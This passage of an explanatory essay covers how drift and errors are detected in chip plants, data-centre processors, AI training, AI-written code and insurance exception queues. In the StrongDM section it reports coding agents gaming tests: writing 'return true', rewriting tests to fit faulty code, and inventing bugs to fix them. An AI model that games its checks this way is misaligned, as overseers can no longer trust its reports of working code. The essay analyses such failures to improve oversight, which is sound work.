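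A fixed sampling plan can easily exceed these limits. Suppose a plant marks even-numbered lots for inspection as they enter production, and two machines share the next step. If the first machine processes the even-numbered lots and the second processes the odd-numbered ones, the plant inspects everything from the first machine and nothing from the second. The overall sampling rate is still the planned 50%, but a fault in the second machine could continue indefinitely.

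*Industrial Implementation of a Dynamic Sampling Algorithm in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Nduhura Munga, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues, 2012) describes a remedy at a French STMicroelectronics plant that made more than 200 products at once. The software waits until lots reach inspection before choosing among them. It scores each possible selection by how close it would leave each machine to its inhibit limit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. A lot has usually passed through several machines, so inspecting the right lot can reset several machines' counts at once.

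In a simulation on three months of the plant's data, the software inspected 10% fewer lots than the plant's existing plan, yet the typical number of wafers at risk fell by 72% and the average maximum by 61%. When the plant began using the method, a first evaluation found that it could skip more than 30% of inspections without putting more wafers at risk. These results are good evidence that a plant can inspect less and still detect problems sooner if its existing plan inspects some machines too often and others too seldom.

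The financial benefit is less certain. The software reduced the number of wafers processed above the limits by about 1.76 million, counting a wafer again at each machine. The researchers assumed that each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being lost and that a lost wafer cost $1,500, which gives a saving of $1.3 million. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the saving would be about $264,000.

About 7.8 million wafers still exceeded the limits in the simulation. Nduhura Munga and colleagues mention that the plant does not always stop a machine that passes its inhibit limit, so it mostly uses the limit to prioritize inspections. The plant would have to enforce the limit to guarantee that losses stay below a maximum, and a shortage of inspection tools would then halt production.

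The method also made it harder to find the cause of a defect. Under the old plan, engineers inspected the same lots at set steps and could see where new defects appeared. A lot that the software chooses may have gone through several machines since its last inspection, and the plant keeps them all running until engineers find the source. The faulty machine can process more wafers in the meantime, which can offset the time saved on inspection.

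A newer approach estimates a wafer's properties from the machine's sensors and measures only some wafers to correct the estimates. Han, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Methods*, tested a version of it on public data from a polishing process. The method tracked drift with fewer measurements but still needed some, because the relation between the sensor readings and the wafer's properties can also drift.

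### Processors that return wrong answers

Computers can also drift, although most software is written as if a processor either calculates correctly or crashes. Operators of large data centres have found that some processors occasionally return a wrong answer with no error signal, which they call silent data corruption. At Meta, a processor calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, and rows went missing from a database as a result.

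*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) estimates that silent data corruption affects about one processor in 1,000. A faulty processor may get most calculations right and fail only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures or voltages. In one experiment, Meta ran the same sequence of calculations on a processor once a day. The processor gave correct results for six months and then began to fail.

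Meta runs calculations with known answers on its machines in two ways. A system called Fleetscanner tests machines for minutes at a time when they are already out of service for maintenance. Another, called Ripple, runs tests that last only milliseconds beside the machine's live work. Dixit and colleagues compared the two on one family of processor faults:

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
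| Share of all detected faults that it finds | 93% | 77% |
| Share that the other system cannot find | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% within reach of both | 5 to 6 months | 15 days |
| Number of tests | 68 million in its lifetime | 2.5 billion a month |

Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance, so it can run longer and more disruptive tests and find more kinds of fault. But a machine may wait months for maintenance and produce wrong answers in the meantime. Ripple finds most of the same faults about ten times as fast, and it catches some that appear only when a processor switches rapidly between tests and ordinary work. Meta therefore has a good reason to use both.

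The percentages add up to 100 only because they leave out faults that neither system found. Fleetscanner found 70 of every 77 faults that Ripple found, or 91%. If it found 91% of all faults, the 93 it detected would imply a total of roughly 102, so both systems would miss about two in 102. But Ripple uses modified versions of Fleetscanner's tests, so the two probably tend to miss the same faults, and the number they both miss is likely to be higher.

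*How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) reports that by 2025 Fleetscanner was covering all of the company's machines every 45 to 60 days. Meta had also added Hardware Sentinel, which analyses the software errors that occur in normal operation instead of running tests. It looks for patterns that point to a single processor core. Meta says Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing methods by 41% but does not specify the measure.

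Google's experience also shows how little a test before deployment can achieve. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips silently corrupt data. For one widely used type of server, they report how Google found the machines with defective chips:

| How Google found the machine | Share |
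|---|---|
| Several days of tests before it began work | 12% |
| Tests after deployment | 29% |
| Analysis of suspicious events, such as crashes | 49% |
| Checks inside the services running on it | 10% |

Each row counts only the machines that the methods above it missed. The last 10% therefore got past all of Google's general methods, and only checks that programmers had built into important services caught them. When Google tested processors it knew to be faulty, the median rate was one wrong output in about 1,200 hours of checking, so a short test could easily miss the fault.

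### Checking AI training while it runs

Training a large AI model can occupy 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for months, and one faulty GPU can spread wrong numbers to all the others. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Tests before deployment found only 25% of them, and another 40% began to fail about a year after entering service. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of faulty GPUs, partly because some faults appear only with the exact operations and data of a real training run.

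ByteDance repeats suspect work on healthy GPUs and compares the results. This requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, down to the last bit. Making training repeatable in this way changed its speed by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

The comparison can slow the work considerably. Checking results only where GPUs exchange data added 4.3% to the running time and could identify the faulty GPU. Checking after every operation could locate the faulty calculation but added 684%. On two GPUs, heavy monitoring made the errors less frequent, probably because it changed the timing of the work, so closer inspection can hide the fault an engineer is looking for.

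*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a less computationally demanding system that ByteDance runs during training. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check the product of matrices A and B, the system adds up each row of the result. It then adds up each row of B and multiplies A by those totals, which takes far less work than the full multiplication. The two sets of totals should agree apart from rounding. If they differ by too much, the system saves the relevant numbers and repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It also compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice.

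Over 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three had caused a visible training failure. Other methods found just one more faulty GPU, whose errors arose in a part of the model that the system did not check. The system also issued 21 less certain warnings. ByteDance traced 11 of them to faulty GPUs, and three came from healthy-looking GPUs early in training, when unusual numbers are common.

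The system slowed training by 0.86%, which added about 300,000 GPU-hours in total, or 17,000 per incident. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs uses 17,000 GPU-hours in less than two hours. If an undetected fault would waste just one day of training on such a cluster, finding it saves 14 times as many GPU-hours as the system uses per incident.

Lei and colleagues also tried both kinds of test on eight machines that had already produced silent errors. Their system detected all eight faults, while the GPU maker's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected two. This comparison is a harder trial for the maker's tests than ordinary use, because all eight machines had passed strict offline tests before they joined the cluster. Earlier work found that such diagnostics catch about 70% of faulty machines.

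### When there is no right answer to compare with

Laboratories, chip plants and data centres can detect drift because they know what the correct result should be. A control sample has a known value, a wafer should have no scratches, and a processor calculating 1.1 to the power of 53 should get about 156.24. The average result across many patients can also serve as a reference, provided that the mix of patients stays the same.

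A letter to a customer or a judgement about an insurance claim has no fixed reference to check it against. The tianpan.co blog post *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) points out that programmers long relied on the same input giving the same output, so they could compare any result with a stored correct one. A language model can answer the same question in two different but equally good ways, so a difference no longer proves a fault. An operator can make the model produce identical output each time, as ByteDance does in training, but matching outputs only show that the processor worked, because a wrong answer would repeat just as exactly.

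One substitute is the usual pattern of the outputs. Meta's divergence detection records the normal range of values for each neuron, a small unit inside an AI model, and looks for values outside that range. An insurer could chart simpler things, such as the length of its letters or the share of claims its software approves. This works like an average of patients' test results and has the same weakness, because an unusual storm can change the claims, and therefore the charted figures, while the software stays the same.

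A control chart can also miss serious errors that cancel out. Say the software handles 1,000 claims a day and normally approves 90% of them. Three-sigma limits for the daily approval rate would be about 87% and 93%. If an update makes the software wrongly approve 20 claims a day and wrongly refuse another 20, it gets 4% of claims wrong, but the approval rate stays at 90% and the chart gives no warning. The AI agents had the opposite problem, since their accuracy held steady while their outputs became much less varied. An operator should therefore chart more than one quantity.

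A fixed set of old cases with agreed answers works like a laboratory's control sample. The operator runs the cases through the software every day and after every update, and any new mistake is a clear sign that something has changed. But the old cases gradually become less like the ones customers send in, just as control materials differ from real blood. The software may also do well on the old cases because its developers have tuned it on them.

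The best available reference for current work is usually a competent person's judgement of a random sample. If the insurer audits 50 of its 1,000 daily decisions and normally finds 1% of those 50 wrong, it should expect one error every two days. A three-sigma chart would raise an alarm on any day with three or more errors, which happens by chance about once every 72 days. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the alarm takes 13 days on average, and the software makes about 260 wrong decisions in that time. If the rate jumps to 5%, the alarm takes about two days. A CUSUM of the daily errors would shorten the delay for the smaller change, but no chart can make it very short with so few errors to count.

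The reviewers' standards can drift too. They may become more lenient as they get used to the software's style, which would lower the recorded error rate even if the decisions were no better. The insurer can check for this by mixing in a few cases that the same reviewers judged months earlier, without telling them which. If their verdicts on those cases have changed, a change in the error rate may come from the reviewers rather than the software.

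## Releasing AI-written code without human review

Code is easier to check automatically than a letter to a customer, because a computer can run it and show what it does. Even so, software teams have usually had a second programmer read each change before merging it into the shared code from which they release their product. AI agents now write changes faster than people can read them. If each change takes half an hour to read, 100 changes a day require 50 hours of reading, more than six people can do in an eight-hour day. A company can instead rely on an automated checker, which is software that accepts or rejects the output of another automated process and may itself be an AI model.

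### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, whose team Willison met, sells software that controls which employees can get into which computer systems. In July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, formed a team with two colleagues, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. They adopted the rules that people must not write code or review it. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) traces the idea to a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in October 2024, which could work through long programming tasks without its mistakes accumulating.

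The agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. An agent that only has to pass a narrow test can write "return true", which reports success regardless of what the program did. If the test is in the same codebase, the agent can also rewrite it to match faulty code.

McCarthy's team therefore wrote scenarios describing how a customer would use the software from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective. McCarthy likens the hidden scenarios to a holdout, data that a machine-learning model does not see in training. They differ from an insurer's random holdouts because somebody has to think of each scenario.

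Much of StrongDM's software contains language models, so the same request can produce different results on different runs. The team replaced pass or fail with a score called satisfaction, the share of all observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model often judges the runs. If it accepts 970 of 1,000, satisfaction is 97%.

The software also has to work with outside services such as Okta, which handles logins, and the messaging service Slack. Thousands of test runs an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits and could look like an attack, so the team had agents build working copies of six services. According to Willison, the agents received a service's public documentation and wrote a program that imitates the service. Taylor added the stricter target that each copy should work with the ready-made code other companies use to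 connect to the real service. The team can also use the copies to simulate failures that would be dangerous on a live system.

StrongDM's *The Principles* describes the resulting loop, in which agents write code, run it, and feed the results back into the next attempt until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

### The case for not reading the code

The alternative to relying on automated checks is often a hurried human review. PostHog, which sells product-analytics software, reports in *Can software factories actually work?* that agents write about 70% of its code changes and people skim at least 80% of those. Skimming leaves a record of human approval but may find few errors.

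Scenarios also test whether the whole product works for a customer, which reading the code cannot show directly. The team can rerun them after every later change, whereas a programmer who read a change carefully in March will not reread it in June, when another change breaks it.

The cost is high but not absurd, and how it compares with the cost of human review depends on the number of changes. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage, or at least $3,000 for a team of three. If programmers cost $100 an hour, reading 100 changes a day would cost $5,000, not including the cost of writing them, while reading 20 would cost $1,000. Willison is less impressed, because spending $20,000 a month per engineer requires a very profitable product.

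In *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026, web.navan.dev), Chauhan argues, as Toyota's engineers might, that when a run fails, the team should repair the part of the process that let the failure happen rather than adjust the instructions until that run succeeds. If software passed its tests but behaved wrongly, for example, the scenario was too weak. Improving the scenario strengthens the check on every later change, which a reviewer's correction to a single change would not do.

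### Errors that scenarios can miss

Chauhan lists several ways such a factory can fail. The checker may test the wrong thing, the agents may learn to satisfy the tests instead of the user, and the copies of outside services may stop matching the real ones.

Scenarios built around customers are particularly poorly suited to testing security. A scenario might confirm that a new employee can open the sales database within a minute of joining, but the serious error in access-control software is letting in someone who shouldn't have access, perhaps by a route no customer would try. A team can write scenarios about attackers, but only for attacks it has thought of. The insecure programs in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* had likewise passed their tests.

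The copied services may themselves be wrong, because agents build them largely from public documentation. If the documentation misdescribes how Okta removes a dismissed employee's access, the copy repeats the mistake, and StrongDM's product may pass every scenario but fail with the real Okta. Testing the copies against existing client code reduces this risk, since that code already works with the real service, but the tests cover only the functions that code uses.

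Repeated attempts weaken a hidden test as well. Suppose a faulty version has a 10% chance of passing all the scenarios. If the agents submit ten different faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the process stops at the first version that passes. This calculation overstates the risk when agents repair real faults between attempts, as they often do. A team can limit the risk by keeping a final set of scenarios that the agents never get feedback from and running it once before release.

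The satisfaction score is an average, so it doesn't show how serious each failure was. If 50 of 10,000 runs fail, satisfaction is 99.5%, whether each failure was a slow page or a stranger getting administrator rights. Life insurers had the same problem when a few applicants they should have declined outweighed many small misclassifications.

Finally, code that works today can be very hard to change next year. In PostHog's summary, Dex Horthy, chief executive of HumanLayer, argues that this will cause software factories in which nobody reads the code to fail. Training rewards a coding model when the tests pass and does not penalise it for making the codebase harder to maintain. A better reward is difficult to design because good structure depends on what customers will ask for later. In Mastra's *The Software Factory* (2026), Horthy says the codebase decays three to six months after people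 stop reading the code.

HumanLayer sells tools for coding agents, so Horthy has a commercial interest in the debate. The three-to-six-month figure comes from experience, not a controlled comparison, and better models may clean up messy code easily. A team could test the claim on its own work by recording how many attempts a routine change takes each month. If the number keeps rising while the changes stay similar, the codebase is probably deteriorating.

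### Correlated errors

An automated checker is most useful when it catches the errors that the agents writing the code tend to make. Suppose agents get 5% of changes wrong and a checker misses 10% of wrong changes, whatever the kind of error. Then 0.5% of all changes (5% × 10%) are wrong and get past the checker.

Now suppose that half of the agents' errors fall into blind spots that the checker shares, so that it never catches them. Those errors make up 2.5% of all changes. The checker still misses 10% of the other errors, which adds 0.25%. The total is 2.75%, five and a half times as many as before. In general, if e is the error rate, m the checker's normal miss rate and s the share of errors in shared blind spots,

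escaped errors = e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

The natural reaction is to add another checker. The next table assumes that the second checker has the same blind spots as the first but is otherwise independent of it:

| Share of errors in shared blind spots | Escaped errors with one checker | With two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.95% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 2.75% | 2.53% |

The second checker removes nine in ten of the errors the first one misses if the two share no blind spots, but fewer than one in ten if half of the original errors fall in shared blind spots.

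Shared blind spots also make the process look better than it is. The independent checker rejects 4.5% of all changes, while the one with shared blind spots rejects 2.25%. A manager who saw rejections halve after switching checkers could easily conclude that the agents had improved. Planting faults to test the checker may not help either. If the planted faults are unlike the ones the agents make, the checker will catch 90% of them and the company will wrongly calculate an escape rate of 0.5%.

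Engineers have known for decades that programmers working separately can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two American universities separately write 27 programs from one specification, then ran them all on a million inputs. The programs were individually good, and even the worst failed on only about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, because the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

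Different language models make similar mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar errors when they came from different companies. Using another company's model to check the code therefore helps less than one might hope.

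The 60% can't be used as s in the formula, because Kim and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and the screening of job applications, and a checker that runs a program has more evidence than a model that answers a question. The results do support the worry in Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) that a language model judging software written by a language model can miss the same errors the writing model missed. Models may also judge their own work leniently, since Epoch AI found in November 2026 that they preferred their own output to better human work.

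Stanford Law School argues that a human tester helps because people bring different assumptions from the code's author. Knight and Leveson's experiment limits that argument, since people share assumptions too. A programmer reading AI-written code will probably still make different mistakes from the model, but their mistakes may not be completely independent.

The surest remedy is a check that works in a different way and doesn't depend on a language model's opinion. A team can replay last week's real customer requests through the old and new versions and look at every difference. It can also run a few scenarios each night against the real Okta and compare the results with those from the copy. Similarly, the machine shop's small drill finds a missing hole however the earlier tool failed.

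### StrongDM's results since February 2026

Neither McCarthy's account nor Chauhan's May 2026 article reports the number of defects, outages or security holes. StrongDM published some of the factory's output. Willison describes one program, a store for AI conversation histories, with about 32,000 lines of code in three languages. Outsiders can inspect it, but it is a small part of what a security company sells. Another release contains three specification files and no code. StrongDM suggests that readers give the files to their own coding agent.

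Delinea, which also sells access-control software, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). The sale is poor evidence about unreviewed code because Delinea bought a whole company with an established product, and the three-person team had existed for less than eight months.

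Two weeks later, Delinea and the security-key maker Yubico (2026) announced a product that returns a person to some of these processes. When an agent reaches a risky step, such as releasing software to customers, the system waits until a person approves it with a physical key. The product is for customers, so the announcement does not show that StrongDM's own team has given up its rules. The key also proves only that a particular person approved the step, and that person may not have read any of the code.

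Chauhan's later advice is more cautious than the original rules. Chauhan prefers to let obvious changes through without review and have a person check risky ones. The agents should also be free to conclude that no change is necessary, because an agent that has to produce something may invent a bug and then fix it.

The StrongDM case shows that a small team can build working software this way, but without a defect rate, we can't tell how often that software is wrong.

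### Surveys and incident counts

Larger data sets cover all AI-assisted programming, including a lot of code that people did read. DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that greater use of AI went with higher throughput and more instability. Instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. A year earlier, AI use had gone with lower throughput (RedMonk, 2025). So teams learned within a year to work faster with AI, but greater use still went with more instability.

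These effects are modest. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the survey measures changes in standard deviations and that the gain was "not a huge improvement". The scale on DORA's summary chart ends at 0.2 standard deviations. The survey also relies on people's descriptions of their own teams at one point in time, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from other teams in other ways. DORA describes AI as an amplifier that strengthens good organisations and worsens the problems of struggling ones.

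DORA followed this in May 2026 with a report on the financial return from AI, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) reports that DORA's model assumes the share of failed releases rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. If the company also doubled its releases from 100 to 200 a month, failures would rise from 5 to 12 a month. The assumed rise from 5% to 6% is an input to a business calculation, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement.

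Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports a far larger effect. In its 2026 data, from *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, incidents per change rose by 242.7%. Developers completed 33.7% more tasks, but bugs per developer rose by 54% and the median time a change spent in review rose by 441%.

A percentage increase like this is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rise from 1 incident per 1,000 changes to 3.4 is a very different problem from a rise from 10 to 34. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* also gives the 242% figure and attributes it to DORA, but it appears to be the Faros result and should not be counted as separate evidence. The article also reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same companies, the number of changes would have to fall by more than half, yet Faros found that developers merged 16.2%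 more. The percentages probably average different groups of companies, so they should not be multiplied together.

The *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* from DX, another vendor, found a less uniform pattern. Many organisations' failure rates had moved by three percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. Some were therefore close to 1% and others close to 7%, so a manager can infer little about any one company from the average.

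### Mergify's opposite result

Mergify sells merge queues, which test each approved change together with the others about to enter the main branch, the shared copy of the code. Two changes can each pass their tests but fail together, for example if one renames a function and the other calls it by its old name. The queue catches these failures before they reach the main branch, and Mergify counts each one as a break.

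In *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones*, Danjou reports on 153,000 merges by about 160 teams over 90 days. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) AI-assisted changes broke the main branch 1.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% for other changes. The AI-assisted changes were larger on average (137 lines versus 84), so their size does not explain the lower rate. Their break rate stayed near 1.7% at every size, while the rate for other changes rose with size from 3.2% to 5.3%. AI-assisted changes had the lower break rate in 21 of the 27 codebases where the two rates differed.

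Mergify detects AI use in a change only when the tool leaves a mark on it, and most of those marks come from Claude Code. The "human" group therefore includes an unknown amount of AI-written code. Teams that leave the marks in place may also be more careful than others. Danjou acknowledges both problems and does not claim that AI writes safer code.

Danjou nevertheless advises companies to stop reviewing AI-assisted changes more strictly than others. The data do not support going that far. A break in the queue is easy to notice, and it happens after the change has passed whatever review the team requires. A change that gives every user administrator rights can go through the queue without causing a break.

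That difference in measurement could explain why Mergify's figures differ from those of Faros. Coding agents usually run the tests themselves and keep working until they pass, so the errors that remain are ones the tests don't catch. In the following example, the first row uses Mergify's rates. The second assumes five incidents per 1,000 human-written changes and applies the Faros increase to get the AI figure.

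| Per 1,000 changes | Written by people | Written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks caught before merging | 44 | 19 |
| Incidents after release | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 49 | 36 |

In this scenario, AI makes fewer errors overall but causes more than three times as many incidents, so Mergify and Faros would both be right. It is unknown whether this happened, because neither company followed the same changes from the queue to the customer.

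Selection could also explain the gap. A team that pays for a merge queue already has automated tests and probably takes them seriously, and according to DORA, AI helps such teams most. Faros's ratio also does not show which changes caused the incidents. Reviewers with more to read than they can manage may also let through more errors that people made.

Team size matters more than AI in Mergify's data. About one merge in 130 broke the main branch on teams of two to five engineers, compared with one in eight on teams of more than 40. A company that doubles its output with agents may have the same problem without hiring anyone, because more changes are in progress at once.

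### How much AI-written code people review

On public open-source projects, a lot of AI-assisted code already goes in without visible review. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared changes that people submitted with the help of AI agents with changes that people submitted without it, in the same projects and over the same period. They counted how many merged changes had received no comment or review from anyone except the author and AI bots. Their counts give these shares:

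| Person who submitted the change | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top half of the existing code's authors | 15% | 61% |
| Among the bottom half | 23% | 58% |
| Had written none of the existing code | 23% | 87% |
| All | 20% | 79% |

The approximately 80% that Gao and colleagues' summary gives for newcomers to the code covers everyone who used AI, and the newcomers' share is higher. Their AI-assisted changes were also merged after about four hours on average, compared with nearly four days for those of newcomers who worked without AI.

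One would expect projects to check strangers' code most carefully, as they did when no AI was involved. Gao and colleagues suspect that people used AI for easy tasks, but they did not analyse the tasks or measure whether the unreviewed changes caused more bugs. Someone may have read a change before merging it without leaving a comment, and its author may have read the agent's code closely before submitting it.

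The last point may explain why fewer than 2% of merged changes lacked human feedback when an agent submitted them under its own account. The person who gave the agent its task then counts as a reviewer. When the same person submits the agent's work under their own name, they count as the author, and the data don't include their review. Part of the gap between 79% and 2% therefore comes from how people are classified. But an author who checks only their own agent's work is still a weaker safeguard than a second person.

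Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Agents completed the remaining changes, roughly 12%, alone. These figures do not show how much code was released without review, because a person may steer an agent without reading the result, or read a change that the agent wrote without help. The 88% measures how much the agents depend on people, but a company deciding what to review needs to know how often the finished code is wrong.

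### Choosing which changes a person must read

A team can sort its code changes so that people read the ones where an error would do the most harm. The procedure below applies to code written by people as well as by agents, and its prices are invented.

1. **List the parts of the system where a person always reads the change.** These include access rights, payments, encryption and anything that deletes or converts stored data, because nobody can reverse a leak and few teams can fully reverse a bad conversion. The list also needs the tests, the scenarios, the copies of outside services and the agents' own permissions. An agent that can alter its checks unseen can pass all of them. Ordinary software can apply the list by looking at which files a change touches, so the agent has no say in the matter.

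2. **Require evidence that the agent cannot write for itself.** For a bug, this means a run that fails before the change and the same run passing afterwards. If a required check cannot run, *Human judgment doesn't leave the software* recommends that the agent stop and submit a draft with the checks it did run, the remaining risks and any decision a person has to make. The agent must not merge the draft.

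3. **Apply Deming's break-even rule to everything else.** Suppose reading a routine update costs $50, a reader catches three in four errors, and an escaped error costs $3,000. Reading pays for itself if more than 50 / (0.75 × 3,000), or about 2.2%, of the updates that pass the automated checks are wrong. With the independent checker described earlier, about 0.5% are wrong, and the team should leave the updates unread. If the checker shares half the agents' blind spots, about 2.8% are wrong, and people should read them all.

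4. **Read a random sample to find out which case applies.** In 300 updates that passed the automated checks, a reader who catches three in four errors would find about one if the true rate is 0.5% and about six if it is 2.8%. The reading costs $15,000. A team that merges 2,000 of these updates a month would otherwise spend $100,000 a month reading all of them, or risk losing about $165,000 a month to errors it does not know about.

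5. **Make unread changes easy to undo.** The team can release each one to 1% of users first and return automatically to the old version if errors rise. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the music service revised its testing, monitoring and capacity for reversing changes as their number grew. An automatic return protects users only from faults that the monitoring can detect, so it does not justify removing anything from the list in the first step.

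6. **Start again when a model changes.** This applies to the model that checks the code as well as the one that writes it. People read every change in the affected class until they have a new estimate. Errors that customers find go back into the scenarios, and the team records which check should have caught each one. If several come from the same part of the system, a person reads all changes to that part from then on.

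## Sending exceptions and alarms to people

A software team that has people read only its riskiest code changes needs those people to have time to read them properly. An insurer has the same need when its software settles most claims alone and sends the rest to a queue, where they wait for a reviewer to decide them.

### How an exception queue works

A rule or a score usually triggers the referral. A rule might refer every claim above $500, or every claim with a missing document. A score is the software's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and the software refers any claim that scores below a threshold. The reviewer typically sees the customer's documents, the reason for the referral and the answer the software would have given.

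The queue holds two kinds of claims. The software cannot finish some of them, perhaps because a document is illegible, so a person has to settle them. For the others, it has a complete answer that a person only has to approve.

Reviewers never see a claim that the software decides wrongly but with a high confidence score. If the software misreads the date of an accident and treats the policy as expired, the rest of the file may look normal. It then rejects the claim with a high score, and the claim never enters the review queue. A higher threshold would send some of these errors to reviewers, but it would also give them more claims to read.

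Suppose the insurer receives 5,000 claims a day and refers 200 of them to four reviewers. Over eight hours they have 4 × 480 / 200 = 9.6 minutes for each claim, if nobody takes a break. With five times as many referrals, they have less than two minutes. This table uses invented figures:

| Software's confidence | Claims a day | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 200 | 60 |
| 80% to 95% | 800 | 80 |
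| Above 95% | 4,000 | 40 |

Suppose reviewers correct 90% of the errors in the claims they review when they have 9.6 minutes per claim, but only 40% when they have under two minutes. Referring the 200 least certain claims then corrects 54 errors, while referring all 1,000 claims below 95% confidence corrects 56, two more for 800 extra referrals. The 40 errors with the highest confidence scores go uncorrected either way.

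Growth also puts pressure on review teams. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article from Insurance Thought Leadership, imagines an insurer whose weekly output rises from 1,000 decisions to 5,000 while its review team stays the same size. The insurer cuts the share it reviews from 10% to 5% and can still say that people review its decisions. If the team can review only 100 a week, the share falls to 2%, and the other 4,900 decisions go out with nobody to correct them. The article adds that in 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, named the difficulty of scaling up human monitoring as a barrier to overseeing AI in use.

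Even a small shortfall creates a growing backlog. If each exception takes ten minutes instead of 9.6, the four reviewers finish 192 of the day's 200, and after 25 working days they are a full day behind. The manager can hire someone, hurry the team or lower the threshold so that fewer exceptions are referred. Lowering the threshold costs nothing that day and shortens the queue at once, so it is as tempting as loosening a tool monitor after a run of false stops.

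### Bainbridge's argument

The exceptions are also harder than the work the reviewers used to do. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* about operators of chemical plants and other automated processes. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

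Average handling times from old records can mislead anyone who uses them to plan staffing. Suppose 80% of claims used to take three minutes and 20% took 20 minutes, for an average of 6.4. A manager with 9.6 minutes available per exception might think the team has time to spare. But if the software now settles all the easy claims, the 200 exceptions take 20 minutes each, or 4,000 minutes in total, which is more than eight reviewers' work.

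Reviewers also lose practice. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An operator who has spent a year only watching the controls may have lost this skill. When the plant behaves oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. People usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

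Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, and that later generations would lack their skills. An insurer could have the same problem. A reviewer who once settled thousands of ordinary claims has a sense of what is ordinary, but someone hired after the software arrived may have seen only strange claims.

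Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A person who responds to an alarm at an automated plant hasn't had that preparation and must act quickly on very little information.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people watching for faults cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also install a computer because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can, and then ask a person to confirm that its decisions are right. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and the person can judge only whether a decision seems acceptable.

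The argument is strongest for processes that cannot simply be stopped, such as flying an aircraft. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive. An insurance claim can usually wait until the next day. This gives a reviewer time to rebuild the context that a control-room operator lacks in an emergency, but it does not restore lost skill.

### How well people catch rare errors

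Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people searching images missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and about 30% when they were rare. Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers behave the same way, they may be good at correcting the software's usual mistakes but still miss a new kind. The exact percentages may not apply to them, though, because reading a claim differs from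 searching a picture.

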